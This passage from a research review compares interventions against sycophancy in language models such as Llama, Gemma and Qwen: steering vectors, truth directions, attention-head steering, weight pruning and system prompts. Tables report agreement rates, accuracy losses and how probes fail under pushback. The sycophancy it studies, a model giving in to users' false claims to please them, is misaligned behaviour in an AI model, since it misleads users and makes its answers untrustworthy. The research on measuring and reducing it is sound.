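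This test is too small to rule out the problem Buchan found. If steering made a model reject 14% of true claims, a test of eight true claims would still produce no failures about 30% of the time. The grading was also lenient. An AI reviewer checked only whether the reply contained the correct fact, so a reply that first disagreed with a true claim and then stated the same fact could pass.

It is also unclear how much of Qwen's reduction in sycophancy came from the roles. Random vectors of the same strength also lowered its preference for the user's view, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Disturbing the activations in almost any direction may make this model somewhat less sycophantic.

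### Amplifying truth

Another approach is to strengthen the truth signal and leave the agreement signal unchanged. If a model combines a general signal for agreement with a general signal for truth, this should help it reject false claims and accept true ones.

Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma with a "truthful" direction from inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that shifts selected attention heads towards true answers. This raised accuracy both before and after the model was challenged, but didn't change the share of correct answers it abandoned. Their own direction reduced that share. At least in this model, therefore, accuracy and the tendency to abandon correct answers respond to different interventions.

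The two directions are somewhat related. About a third of the top 32 heads for one were also in the top 32 for the other, whereas unrelated lists would share only about four of Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads. Within heads, the average cosine between the directions was −0.22. If the direction for giving in is agreement minus truth, that cosine would make the truth component about 0.23 times as large as the agreement component. This estimate is rough because the cosine between two trained probes can be misleading, but it fits the finding that truth steering did little to stop reversals.

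Ying and colleagues tested several truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed the model's preference between them:

change = [log P(right) − log P(wrong)] after steering − [log P(right) − log P(wrong)] before steering

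Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the preference for the right answer by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which detects falsehood across all the domains, lowered it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. These effects are small. If the right answer is twice as likely as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 makes it 2.1 times as likely.

The effects were larger on questions where the model was already confident. In the top tenth by confidence, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. Steering did almost nothing where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely, while the probability of the right one stayed the same.

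Amplifying truth seems poorly suited to fixing sycophancy, because this steering mostly reinforces answers that are already firm, while users more easily change the less firm ones. It is also hard to choose which direction to strengthen. The general direction detects sycophantic falsehoods, but strengthening it makes plain answers slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that it mixes factual information with information related to sycophancy. The directions that help with plain facts come from probes that mostly fail to detect sycophantic falsehoods.

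However, the SimpleQA questions didn't include user opinions, so the experiment cannot show whether any of Ying and colleagues' directions would reduce sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues' result suggests that an ordinary truth direction would not, but it comes from one small model. The obvious next test is to apply Ying and colleagues' directions to questions in which the user makes a claim, with some claims true and others false.

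### Losing accuracy and corrections

An intervention can also lower accuracy while barely reducing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues compared their weight pruning with a steering vector and two system prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. One prompt instructed the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to point out errors gently. The other instructed it to put truth above approval and not to change its answer just because the user pushed back. The table gives percentages.

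| Intervention | Gives in to the user | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 62.4 | 57.0 |
| Steering vector | 55.0 | 21.6 | 45.0 |
| Gentle prompt | 21.8 | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| Firm prompt | 43.2 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| Weight pruning | 37.5 | 61.6 | 57.7 |

The steering vector was the average difference between activations with and without a user's wrong suggestion. Shapira and colleagues chose its layer and strength based on how much steering favoured the correct answer over the suggested one. They did not penalise side effects, which may explain the large loss of accuracy on trivia. The same vector raised the rate at which Llama reversed its moral judgements under pressure from 33% to 66%. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering had very little effect on sycophancy but also reduced accuracy much less.

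Some of the lost accuracy may reflect a change in how the models answered rather than a loss of knowledge. Llama's score on MMLU-Pro did not fall under any of these interventions.

Steering only when a probe detects sycophancy could limit side effects, but Shapira and colleagues' results show that a probe can become unreliable when the kind of pressure changes. Averaged over two models, their probe classified 99.4% of examples correctly when the user's influence took a familiar form, but only 50.8% when the user pushed back after an answer. Its AUROC under pushback was 0.786, so it could still rank the replies to some extent, but the original threshold no longer worked. A system that relied on this probe would have to detect the kind of pressure and use a new threshold for each.

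Even with a perfect probe, an intervention would still need to preserve good corrections, and very few studies test this. Weight pruning is the only intervention in the next table with separate results on all four measurements. It weakened reliable corrections and halved the effect of a user's correct assertion on Llama's log-odds. The studies use different models and measures, so the table is better for finding gaps than for ranking methods.

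| Intervention | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims | Accuracy without an opinion | Well-supported corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues | 0.63 to 0.56, on opinions | not tested | MMLU little changed | not tested |
| Pinpoint tuning, Chen and colleagues, 2024 | falls as much as with full fine-tuning, or more | not tested | little loss of general ability | not tested |
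| Attention-head steering, Genadi and colleagues | answers abandoned: 40.7% to 34.4% (Gemma), 51.7% to 25.0% (Llama) | not tested | 52.4% to 54.8% (Gemma), 51.8% to 51.2% (Llama) | not tested |
| Difference-in-means steering, Buchan | falls 89% on sycophantic topics, mostly matters of taste | falls 14% with a friendly prompt, 30% with a neutral one | not tested | not tested |
| Role vectors, Kelkar and colleagues | falls 68% to 98% as much as with contrastive activation addition, on opinions | correct fact stated for 8 of 8 true claims (Skeptic and Judge, Qwen) | not tested | not tested |
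| Agreement steering, Vennemeyer and colleagues | changes moderately on SycophancyEval | almost unchanged | not tested | not tested |
| Opinion-head ablation, Chen and colleagues, 2026 | most of it disappears | not tested | falls by at most 6 points for any one head (Llama) | not tested |
| Weight pruning, Shapira and colleagues | 57.4% to 37.5% (Llama), 51.3% to 29.4% (Qwen) | effect of a user's true claim falls 50% (Llama), 30% (Qwen) | mostly within a few points | effect falls 53% (Llama), 25% (Qwen) |
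| Preference training, Pandey | 28% to 2% (Mistral), 52% to 28% (Gemma) | not tested | not tested | not tested |
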